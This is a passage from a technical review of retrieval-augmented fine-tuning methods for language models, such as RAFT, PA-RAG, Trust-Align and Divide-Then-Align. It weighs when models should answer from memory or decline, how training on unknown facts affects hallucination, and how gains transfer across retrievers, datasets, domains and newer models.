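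The test also has to separate relevance from the model's confidence, since confidence may be the only cue behind Knowledgeable-R1's results. Researchers could use questions the model can answer unaided and questions it can't, pairing each with a passage that answers it and a near-identical one that doesn't. If the model responds to relevance, it should rely more on the passage that answers the question in both groups. If it responds only to its own confidence, its reliance on context will differ between the two groups of questions but not between the two passages for the same question.

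## Answering from memory or declining to answer

A model that recognises useless passages still needs something to do when it has no others. RAFT and paraphrase PA-RAG train it to answer from memory. Divide-Then-Align, the method of Sun and colleagues, trains it to decline when neither the passages nor its memory holds the answer. Trust-Align, which Song, Sim and colleagues proposed in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024), trains it to decline whenever the passages don't hold the answer. Suppose the search for the Oberoi question returns only the Jakarta hotel. The three policies are:

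| Training | Model remembers Delhi | Model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT, paraphrase PA-RAG | Answer | Answer |
| Divide-Then-Align | Answer | Decline |
| Trust-Align | Decline | Decline |

The disagreement in the middle column is about what users want. A tourist will be happy with "Delhi" from memory, but a lawyer who has to cite a document will not. In the right-hand column, an answer can only be a guess. RAFT and paraphrase PA-RAG train the model to answer anyway, on the assumption that training has already put the collection's facts into its weights.

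### What a wrong answer costs

Give a right answer one point, a wrong answer −c points and declining zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c).

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores zero. The model should then answer when its chance of being right is above 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3, and 90% for c = 9.

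Ordinary accuracy does not penalise wrong answers (c = 0), so the threshold is zero and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better than declining. People who choose training methods by accuracy will therefore favour answering from memory, however poor the model's memory is. Accuracy is still a fair way to compare models that answer every question, because the model with the most right answers also has the fewest wrong ones, but this no longer holds when one model declines and another doesn't.

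An experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, shows how much. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S, a 2023 model, on questions without passages. The model could not answer half of these questions beforehand. In a second version, they replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The last three columns give their results under the scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

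| Target for unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43 | −14 | −128 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 36 | 14 | −31 |

The model that always answers gets more questions right, but it scores lower than the model that sometimes declines once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a fifth of the reward for a right one. When the penalty is three times the reward (c = 3), both models score worse than they would by declining every question, because even the model that sometimes declines is right on only 61.8% of the questions it answers.

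### When the training covered the question

Answering from memory is reasonable when the question concerns a fact from the training documents that the model has retained. On Bhushan and colleagues' first IBM book, the paraphrase PA-RAG model was right 91.0% of the time after failed retrieval, and the RAFT model 76.0%. If c is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, answering all of these questions scores better than declining them up to a c of about 10 for paraphrase PA-RAG and about 3 for RAFT. However, the test questions came from the same generated pool as the training questions. In the same team's follow-up, on the long articles of QuALITY, a RAFT-trained Mistral was right on 43.2% of all questions, including those where retrieval succeeded. At that rate, answering everything scores worse than declining once c exceeds 0.76.

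Problems arise when a question falls outside what the training covered, such as one about a section added to the manual last week. If retrieval misses that section, the answer is in neither the model's memory nor the retrieved documents. RAFT's distractor-only examples train the model to answer in this situation and never to decline. RetRobust and TRACE filter out some of the questions that reward guessing, but neither replaces them with examples of declining.

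Sun and colleagues tested RetRobust and RAAT, a similar method, on 3,000 questions. For roughly 30% of them, neither the model's memory nor the retrieved documents held the answer, yet both models answered every question, even when the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply. The untuned Llama-2 models never declined either, so the training did not teach them to decline, but it did not make them stop declining. Joren and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model stop. Their untuned Mistral-7B declined 11.8% of questions from Musique, a set that requires combining several facts. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples with their normal answers, it declined none, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%.

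### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues called a fact unknown if PaLM 2-S never produced it in 170 attempts with varied prompts. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. By that point, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 55.8% on facts the original model had reliably recalled, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point.

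They summarised all their runs with a fitted line:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. The harm thus arrives as the new facts stick, which is also when RAFT's distractor-only examples would start to provide the recall they are for. A weaker version of the effect showed up on kinds of question that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had picked up a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

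Two later tests separate the habit of guessing from plain forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. They then taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some names were recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned both kinds perfectly, but its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points with the recombined names and by 0 to 4 points with the codes. A general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between similar names. On this explanation, learning that Bergadena is in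 Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan there too, and a manual full of product names that resemble older ones is riskier training material than one full of part numbers.

They also found a remedy, which was to keep a copy of the model from after the first pass and penalise the model in training for drifting from that copy's output probabilities. The loss of old knowledge fell from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Paraphrase PA-RAG's replay buffer, which trains on the untuned model's own replies, uses a similar idea. Updating only the attention layers protected old knowledge equally well, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts, which would defeat RAFT's purpose.

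Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested guessing more directly. They split the replies in an instruction-tuning set into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew a contradiction. Another model then cut the unknown claims from the replies, or turned a reply into a refusal if too little remained. They asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people:

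| Training set | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Unrecalled claims removed, some refusals added | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The middle row is an older method that filters claims by the probability the model gives them. Its results show that removing unfamiliar claims helps even when the model refuses no more often. In the last row, the model refused almost entirely on people about whom the ordinarily trained model made things up, but the refusals also halved the amount of correct information. The figures imply that the model gave up about 2,500 supported claims to avoid about 7,000 unsupported ones, which is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does more than 0.36 times as much harm as a supported one does good. Becker and colleagues also report a score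 that treats every refusal as fully correct, which rises from 34.1 to 76.4. That score has the opposite fault to accuracy, since a model that refused everything would score 100. None of these experiments put passages in the prompt, so they apply to RAFT only by analogy.

### Trust-Align: decline unless the documents answer

Song and colleagues built Trust-Align from about 10,000 questions in three public datasets. They paired each question with different combinations of useful and useless documents, which gave roughly 70,000 prompts, and ran a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. On about 41,000 prompts, the model answered when it should have refused, refused when it should have answered, got claims wrong or cited badly. They kept the worst half of these replies, about 19,000, as the rejected answers for DPO. When the documents were sufficient to answer the question, GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer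 from the reference claims, with citations. Otherwise, the preferred answer was a fixed refusal.

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B answered and how often the five retrieved documents supported an answer. FRONT is an earlier method that trains models to cite.

| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents support an answer | 64.3% | 29.5% | 20.7% |
| Untuned, two worked examples in the prompt | 1.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
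| FRONT | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Trust-Align | 56.4% | 22.4% | 15.5% |

The prompted model refused almost every question, while the model trained to cite sources refused almost none. Trust-Align refused at close to the right rate on all three datasets, though slightly too often. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from the training data, the model again answered every ASQA question.

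The matching rates don't show that the model refused the right questions. It scored between 63.6 and 70.7 out of 100 on a measure that averages its success at choosing when to answer and when to refuse. In line with the policy, the measure counts a correct answer from memory as an error. Song and colleagues acknowledge that many applications expect a model to use what it knows.

### Divide-Then-Align: decline only when both sources fail

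Sun and colleagues label each training question twice. They sample ten answers without passages, and the model counts as knowing the answer only if all ten are right. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer, and it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 cases. The labels determine 10,000 preference pairs:

| Where the answer is | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
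| Passages and memory | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Memory only | Correct answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; "I don't know" |
| Passages only | Correct answer | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the correct answer |

In the last row, the correct answer is also rejected, because rewarding a right answer without support may encourage speculation. The loss combines DPO, ordinary imitation of the preferred answer, and a term that trains a small classifier to predict which row a question belongs to. Imitation and DPO were both necessary. Without imitation, the model declined only 3.5% of the questions that neither source could answer. Without DPO, it declined 78.6% of them, but it also declined so many others that it got 38.8% of the answerable questions right,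 compared with 63.7% for the full method.

The reported rates make it possible to work out what RetRobust gained and lost from this training:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust (Llama-2-13B) | 51.6% | 48.4% | 0% |
| With Divide-Then-Align | 49.3% | 26.3% | 24.4% |

The training gave up 2.3 points of right answers and avoided 22 points of wrong ones, so it raises the score once the penalty for a wrong answer is about a tenth of the credit for a right one. However, it made the model worse at falling back on memory, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.8% on questions where only the model's memory held the answer. The improved model is right on 65.3% of the questions it answers, which is still too low for a positive score when the penalty is three times the credit (c = 3).

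Sun and colleagues also tried a rule like Trust-Align's, training the Llama-2-7B version to decline whenever the passages lacked the answer. The model's overall score fell from 64.1 to 58.9, and its accuracy on the memory-only questions fell from 68.9% to 43.4%. The overall score gives credit for answers from memory, so it favours their own policy.

The ten-out-of-ten rule labels a question "I don't know" when the passages fail, even if the model answers it correctly nine times in ten. By the decision rule, that label is correct only if c exceeds 9. An operator with a lower c would want a looser rule, which requires relabelling the data and training again.

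### More passages, fewer refusals

Even models that can decline do so less once they have passages to read. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 examples that people had labelled. On FreshQA, whose questions concern changing facts, adding passages cut Gemini's refusals from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of that drop is welcome, because 77.4% of the questions came with sufficient context. The problem lies in the rest. Among the 115 labelled examples, 52 had insufficient context, and these leading models of 2024 handled them as follows:

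| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answering pays while c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 0.24 |

Some of the correct answers combined retrieved text with the model's memory. For example, a passage might name the actresses in a film, while the model's memory supplied the part one of them had played in a television series. A model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would not give these answers.

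Joren and colleagues then tried to teach Mistral-7B to decline by changing 400 of its 2,000 training answers to "I don't know". When they changed answers only for questions with insufficient context, the model declined 2.2% of Musique questions, compared with 11.8% for the untuned model, and its wrong answers rose to 74.8%. They may have changed too few answers, since Sun and colleagues found that abstention kept improving until about 70% of the training questions had "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever saved version of each model gave the most correct answers, a criterion with c = 0, which can't have helped.

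### Declining with the answer in memory

*In RAG We Trust?* (September 2026) tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that declined to answer in every run with irrelevant passages, because its prompt limited it to the context. Even with the passages the search returned, the model scored 77.6%, compared with 83.7% with no passages.

Answering from memory would have earned 83.7 − 16.3c points per 100 questions, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Declining every question was therefore the better policy only if that penalty was more than five times the reward for a right answer. The result comes from one compressed model with no retrieval training and from 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places, which models remember unusually well. Still, it shows that prompt wording alone can stop a chat model from falling back on memory, whereas RetRobust and RAAT kept answering when the prompt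 allowed them to decline. An operator who moves from one kind of model to the other can't assume that the same prompt will have the same effect.

### Leaving the decision to a separate model

Both faults come from using one set of weights to answer and to decide whether to answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, separate the two tasks. They use Pythia-12B, a 2023 model, and retrieve documents from its public pre-training text. One copy of Pythia, fine-tuned as a classifier, checks up to ten retrieved documents for one that is sufficient to answer the question. The system passes the first sufficient document to a second copy, which writes the answer, or replies "I don't know" if there is none. The table gives their F1 score, which combines the share of replies that were right with the share of answerable questions the system got right.

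| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answering model untrained | 40.0 | 46.6 |
| Answering model trained | 19.7 | 58.6 |

The best method without retrieval scored 40.1. Training the answering model halved its score when it was used without a classifier, because every training prompt had contained a relevant document and the model had learned to rely on whatever it was given. Schumacher and colleagues' golden-only model failed in the same way. This reliance does no harm when a classifier runs first, so a classifier can serve part of the purpose that the training mixture serves in RAFT and RetRobust.

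The classifier judges documents, which tests the model's memory indirectly, and only because the documents come from the model's own pre-training data. Few developers publish that data. Only 594 of the 11,266 test questions were unanswerable, so the score mostly reflects how well the system answers. Kusuma and colleagues also found that the pre-training text contained answers to 94.7% of the questions that a consistency rule like Sun and colleagues' would call unanswerable. The rule can still be right for deciding when to reply, because that decision depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly, and a model often can't recall what it has read.

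Joren and colleagues estimate that chance more directly and leave the generator unchanged. A small statistical model combines the generator's own rating of its answer with a yes-or-no label for sufficient context, and the system declines when the combined score is too low. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. An operator can raise the cut-off when errors become more harmful, without new training data. With Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the label for sufficient context did not improve on using the model's own rating alone.

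## How far the trained behaviour carries over

Most of the gains described so far come from tests that closely match the training, with the same documents, the same style of question and usually the same retriever. All of these change in real use. Some experiments test a trained model under new conditions. Others repeat the training from scratch on another model or in another field, which can show that the training method works there but not that an already trained model would.

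### Different retrieval over the same documents

Zhang and colleagues tested the mildest change, a different number of passages. For *RAFT*, they trained models with different numbers of distractors beside the golden passage, then tested them with the retriever's top three passages and with other numbers. The best number of training distractors differed between question sets, so an operator would have to tune it for each collection. Models trained with distractors kept steadier scores as the number of test passages changed, which is useful to anyone who later decides to retrieve more or fewer. But each model still answered the kind of questions it had trained on. The team also calls RAFT independent of the retriever, although it did not check this by training with one retriever and testing with another.

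Yoran and colleagues did make that switch with RetRobust, training it on passages from Google and testing it with both Google and ColBERTv2, an open-source retriever that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives scores for RetRobust and for the same model fine-tuned without passages, both tested with the top-ranked passage.

| | Google, RetRobust | Google, trained without passages | ColBERTv2, RetRobust | ColBERTv2, trained without passages |
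|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.7 | 42.8 | 43.5 | 41.5 |
| 2WikiMQA | 66.9 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 54.4 |
| StrategyQA | 70.1 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 65.9 |

ColBERTv2's passages were less useful than Google's, and RetRobust lost up to 9.3 points with them. The closed-book model lost about as much, so RetRobust's average lead was 2.7 points with either retriever. What RetRobust had learned about using passages did not depend on Google's results.

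However, retrieval settings chosen for an untuned model may not suit the tuned one. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* compares splitting handbooks into 1,000-character passages with splitting them at section headings. The untuned Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, scored 64.6% with whole sections and 62.3% with fixed-length passages. After fine-tuning, it scored 77.6% with whole sections and 79.8% with fixed-length passages. Each gap is about 15 questions out of 697, but the same reversal appeared when the training prompts included passages. The paper suggests that an untuned model needs a full explanation, while a tuned one needs only the missing fact, which is more likely to appear in short, overlapping passages.

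### Shorter questions about the same manual

Bhushan and colleagues wrote a second set of test questions about their two IBM books, each with an answer of at most eight words. The table shows paraphrase PA-RAG's lead over RAFT, in points, on the ordinary questions and on the short-answer ones, with Mixtral as the grader.

| | Book 1, ordinary | Book 1, short | Book 2, ordinary | Book 2, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
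| Mistral-7B | 12.5 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.7 | 5.1 | 12.2 | 9.8 |

The lead shrank in all six cases. The grader was told to mark a reply correct only if it contained all the important information in the reference answer, and many ordinary answers ran to several sentences. Training on five full answers to each question probably helps a model give complete replies, which matters less when the answer is a single name or number. Paraphrase PA-RAG still beat the untuned models by 15 to 21 points on the short questions, so it kept most of its advantage over them.

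### Facts the model already knew

The IBM books were newer than the models' training data. To see what happens with familiar material, Bhushan and colleagues took 50 documents and 50 questions from CLAPNQ, a set of real Google queries with human-written answers from Wikipedia. Mistral-7B had probably read most of these facts already. The team generated training questions from the documents as before, and Mixtral again graded the answers. The table shows numbers of questions, converted from the team's percentages.

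| | Untuned | RAFT | Paraphrase PA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after successful retrieval (24 questions) | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| Correct after failed retrieval (26 questions) | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Correct overall (50 questions) | 39 | 37 | 39 |
| Token recall | 46.7% | 35.7% | 47.7% |

Paraphrase PA-RAG and the untuned model had the same overall accuracy. Training raised accuracy from 65.4% to 80.8% when retrieval failed but lowered it from 91.7% to 75.0% when retrieval succeeded. These changes cancelled out because retrieval succeeded for only 48% of the questions. If it had succeeded for 80% and the accuracies in each case had stayed the same, the trained model would have scored about ten points below the untuned model.

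Each percentage is based on about 25 questions, and the whole effect comes from four questions in each direction, or three when Llama, the second grader, scored the answers. Chance could easily produce differences that small. But the same method reduced Mistral's reading accuracy by far more in the team's later experiment on the QuALITY articles. Together, these results make it doubtful that the method's reading gains on the IBM books would extend to other material.

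RAFT's 11-point fall in token recall is probably less serious than it looks. Mixtral marked only two fewer of RAFT's answers correct than of the untuned model's, and Llama marked the same number correct for all three models. Much of the fall may come from answers that are shorter or worded differently. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that RAFT's single answer per question led to overfitting. They also point out that the generated questions covered only 49% of a document on average, and the untuned model had probably already learned the rest.

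### Question sets left out of training

PA-RAG does not assume a fixed collection of documents, so Wu and colleagues had more reason to test it on other data. They trained on questions from ASQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions and held out TriviaQA for testing. On TriviaQA, exact match for Llama-2-7B rose from 67.69% to 72.52%. The table compares the percentage-point gains on TriviaQA with the average gains on the three training datasets.

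| | Exact match, training sets | Exact match, TriviaQA | Citation recall, training sets | Citation recall, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.8 | 4.8 | 56.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 23.6 | 19.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.2 | 6.8 | 33.2 | 28.3 |

For every model, about 85% of the gain in citing carried over to TriviaQA, but only 45% to 81% of the gain in accuracy did. Citing probably carried over well because citing a source for each claim is much the same task whatever the question. The comparison slightly understates how well accuracy carried over, because Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B already answered about two thirds of TriviaQA's questions correctly and had less room to improve.

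TriviaQA is also not very far from the training data. Its questions differ, but the passages came from the same copy of Wikipedia through the same retriever. Even so, preference PA-RAG lost almost all of its lead over RetRobust, which Wu and colleagues ran on the same passages. With Llama-2-13B, preference PA-RAG led by 15 to 20 points on the three datasets it had trained on and by 0.4 points on TriviaQA. The lenient exact-match measure may explain some of this, since it favours replies that name many people.

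Llama-2-7B trained only to imitate the preferred answers scored 64.59% on TriviaQA, 3.1 points below the untuned model, although it gained 1.5 points on Natural Questions. Robustness training without the completeness stage showed a similar pattern, with far more damage on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. Testing only on Natural Questions would not have revealed either problem.

### Questions that need different reasoning

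Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on a mixture of StrategyQA and 2WikiMQA questions, then tested it on two datasets further from the training data. Bamboogle has 120 questions, such as what the top airspeed of the third-fastest bird is. Fermi has 286 questions that call for an estimate, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received, and scores answers by order of magnitude. Because the Fermi questions require an equation before the answer, the researchers gave the trained models one worked example in the prompt. The untuned model had four or five worked examples, none of which included a passage.

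| Set and passage at test time | Untuned, with worked examples | Trained without passages | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle, no passage | 47.4 | 40.8 | not tested |
| Bamboogle, top-ranked | 68.0 | 57.4 | 64.7 |
| Bamboogle, low-ranked | 41.4 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| Bamboogle, random | 39.5 | 29.8 | 43.6 |
| Fermi, no passage | 27.7 | 29.3 | not tested |
| Fermi, top-ranked | 27.4 | 31.3 | 29.2 |
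| Fermi, low-ranked | 24.0 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| Fermi, random | 22.1 | 25.3 | 27.6 |

RetRobust beat the closed-book model on Bamboogle by 7 to 14 points, compared with two or three points on familiar questions. This larger lead overstates how well the training transferred, because closed-book fine-tuning had lowered the Bamboogle score without passages from the untuned model's 47.4 to 40.8, and RetRobust mostly avoided or repaired that loss.

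RetRobust's resistance to useless passages carried over to new question sets, but its better use of good ones did not, at least on Bamboogle. When both models received the top-ranked passage, RetRobust beat the untuned model by 4.7 to 10.9 points on the three sets from its original training but was 3.3 points behind on Bamboogle. With random passages, it was 4.1 points ahead on Bamboogle and 5.5 ahead on Fermi. The sets are small and the numbers of worked examples differed, and Yoran and colleagues say that the odd results may reflect either a failure to generalise or the example in the prompt.

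*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) tests transfer more widely, with question sets from 8 sources in 13 domains. It finds that standard fine-tuning fails to generalise effectively to domains outside the training data, and instead uses sequence-level distillation, in which a model trains on complete answers written by a stronger one. RAFT and preference PA-RAG already take their target answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, while RetRobust's single-fact training uses the short answers that come with the dataset. This difference in target answers might matter as much for transfer as the choice of passages, which would fit with Deußer and colleagues' gains on financial rulebooks that were new to their models.

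### RAFT in other languages and fields

Several later studies report on "RAFT" in new settings, but they don't all use the name for the same training. It helps to check what each one put in the prompts before comparing their results.

| Study | Task and model | Golden passage in training | Distractors in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese search queries, Qwen-1.5-7B | Always | Four, mostly from other questions |
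| Reactor examination | Multiple-choice exam, Gemma 4 31B | Only if the search finds one | Only the search's own mistakes |
| *SimCRAFT* | Planning satellite-image analysis, Qwen2.5-7B | Usually | None in its "vanilla RAFT"; occasional in its own method |

Zhao and colleagues stayed closest to the Berkeley recipe, though GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning. Their Chinese questions came from users of Baidu's search engine. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Given passages, the untuned model scored 26.1 and the closed-book fine-tuned model scored 39.9. RAFT scored 57.8, or 42.3 without reasoning in the targets. The mixture of passages therefore added only 2.3 points to closed-book fine-tuning, and the reasoning added another 15.6. The original English results showed a similar pattern.

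On PubMedQA's yes-or-no medical questions, RAFT led the closed-book model with passages by 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 in the original. The gain also depended on the kind of question. On HotpotQA, RAFT answered 50.7% of the questions that compare two things and 36.3% of those that link one fact to another, as the Oberoi question does. Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so they repeated the method in a new language but did not test whether a model trained on one dataset transfers to another.

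The reactor study used questions from a licensing exam for US nuclear plant operators, where the pass mark is 80%. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write explanations for 3,577 questions from the official question banks and fine-tuned Gemma on them. They tested on 14 past papers, after removing training questions with the same wording. The ordinary version trained on questions alone, while the "RAFT" version also had the top four search results in each training prompt.

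| | Score without passages | Score with passages | Papers passed with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 51.9% | 62.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned without passages | 75.6% | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |
| "RAFT" | not applicable | 77.5% | 5 of 14 |

The "RAFT" version answered 16 fewer questions correctly than ordinary fine-tuning. The reactor study offers three possible reasons. The target explanations came from different passages than those in the prompts. The handbooks were so closely focused on the exam that the search rarely returned anything distracting, leaving little for robustness training to improve. And learning to handle passages may have used up some of the capacity of a small LoRA adapter. No experiment in the study tests these reasons separately. Because the training had no planted distractors, no chosen golden fraction and no quotations, the result is weak evidence against the Berkeley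 recipe. The study does show that a model fine-tuned closed-book can still make good use of retrieved passages, which raised its score by 4.2 points.

One exam paper also suggests a limit to the benefits of fine-tuning. On the 2015 paper for boiling-water reactors, the untuned model scored 3.7 points below its average for that reactor type, while the fine-tuned model with passages scored 11.3 points below its own average. The researchers infer that the question banks had little on that paper's topics. If so, searching the handbooks did not make up for the gap. But each paper has only about 50 questions, so chance alone could move a score by as much as 11 points.

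### Planning with retrieved procedures

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SimCRAFT*, applied the idea to choosing actions rather than answering questions. Their model plans how to analyse satellite images. If asked to check for illegal digging near the Terracotta Army between 2022 and 2026, for example, it should find suitable images, correct them for the sensor and the atmosphere, compare them across dates and measure the changed area. The retriever supplies up to two standard procedures for similar tasks. The training target is always a correct plan, which a program has checked for errors such as a missing file or a sensor that lacks the required band.

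What the team calls vanilla RAFT always trains with the procedures as retrieved. Its own method sometimes swaps one for an unrelated procedure and sometimes changes a detail, such as the name of the satellite, while leaving the target alone. Schumacher and colleagues treated altered dates in much the same way. On 500 test tasks, the share of successful plans was:

| Noise in training | Successful plans |
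|---|---|
| None ("vanilla RAFT") | 78.6% |
| Unrelated procedures | 81.7% |
| Changed details | 80.4% |
| Both | 83.2% |

Applying the noise with a probability of 15% gave the best result. At 50% the score fell to 76.9%, lower than with no noise. By contrast, training on Amiraz and colleagues' hard set improved reading over the untuned model, even though half its prompts left out the golden passage. A plan needs several steps in the right order, and a 7-billion-parameter model may need to see the right procedure more often to learn that. If including the golden passage in a certain share of prompts works for short answers, the same share can't be assumed to work for planning.

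The team also tested the finished model, without further training, on two outside benchmarks. On KnowFlow-Bench, which has 324 tasks annotated by experts, its success rate was 79.4%, 3.8 points below its score on the original test. A model given ordinary fine-tuning without procedures dropped 10.8 points, to 62.8%. KnowFlow-Bench is a weaker test of transfer than it appears, because it comes from the same earlier project as the library of procedures.

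ThinkGeo is a harder test because other researchers built it and it has its own 14 tools. The trained model succeeded on 58.3% of its 486 tasks, compared with 29.5% for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B and 61.8% for GPT-4. Most of the gain over the untuned model therefore carried over to new tasks and tools, the best transfer in any of these experiments. But Wang, Yao and colleagues did not run ordinary fine-tuning or their noise-free version on ThinkGeo, so the transfer may come more from 13,503 training examples of careful planning than from practice with bad procedures.

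### Newer models

Sager, Cabaza and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning in an evolving LLM landscape*, applied RAFT to Llama-2-7B, the model in the original experiments, and to the newer Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They compared each with its instruction-tuned version and found that RAFT considerably improved Llama-2-7B but not the other two. They conclude that RAFT can improve accuracy only for older models.

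A plausible reason is that newer models already read documents better, so they had less to gain from the training and more to lose. Much of the original improvement came from teaching Llama-2 the expected form of an answer, which later chat models handle better. Bhushan and colleagues' results on IBM Book 1 are consistent with this. After successful retrieval, the untuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B answered 86.0% and 87.2% of questions, fewer than Mistral-7B, and RAFT lowered their scores by only 3.1 and 1.5 points, at most half of Mistral's loss. All three models gained about 15 points after failed retrieval, so RAFT improves overall accuracy when retrieval succeeds less than 83% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 91% for Llama-2-13B, compared with 71% for Mistral.

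Sager and colleagues' conclusion is still too broad. In the 2026 follow-up to paraphrase PA-RAG, RAFT improved both Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B on Book 1 but lowered both models' scores on QuALITY. The effect seems to depend on whether the documents contain facts the model lacks and whether the training questions cover those facts well. In *SimCRAFT*, Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, reached 84.7% after training, slightly above the older Qwen2.5-7B's 83.2%, but Context-DPO left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged. A method's success on one generation of models is poor evidence that it will work on the next, and whether results improve or worsen depends on the skill.

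### Can prompting replace the training?

Prompting and separate checks already matched some of the gains from this training in 2023. Yoran and colleagues prompted an untuned Llama-2-70B, which scored 38.8% on Natural Questions with low-ranked passages and 33.6% with random ones. RetRobust, their fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, scored 37.9% and 33.8%. Prompting worked this well only with the right examples, since examples with top-ranked passages cut the larger model's score on random passages to 28.8%. RetRobust was clearly better only with good passages, although its noisy training was meant to help with bad ones.

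The same researchers tried a filter that needs no training of the answering model. A small model with 407 million weights, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checked whether the passage supported the answer. If the passage didn't, the system gave the answer the model had produced without it. With random passages, the filter brought the untuned 13B model back to within 0.2 points of its no-passage score on all five question sets. On Bamboogle it scored 47.4, above RetRobust's 43.6. But the filter was too strict when the search worked, and it cut the score on 2WikiMQA from 56.0 to 39.9. The researchers examined 25 cases per set and found that in about half of them the filter had wrongly rejected a passage that supported the answer.

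For models of 2025, the nearest evidence is *SimCRAFT*'s comparison on its own test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, produced successful plans for 83.8% and 84.1% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% for the trained 7B model, a gap of three to five tasks out of 500. The 7B model was better at filling in every setting exactly, scoring 79.6% against 74.5% for GPT-5 and 75.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It had an advantage over the larger models, because its training tasks came from the same generator as the test. GPT-4 with the procedures in its prompt also beat the 7B model on KnowFlow-Bench, by 82.6% to 79.4%. On these figures, special training mainly helps a small model perform like a much larger one.

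Fine-tuning a small model can be worthwhile even if a larger one responds well to prompts, because some teams can't use a larger model over the internet. The reactor researchers chose an open model that runs on one workstation because plant operators often aren't allowed to send their documents to an outside company, and regulators want to inspect the weights and training data. The satellite team wanted a planner that could run on a drone or a satellite.

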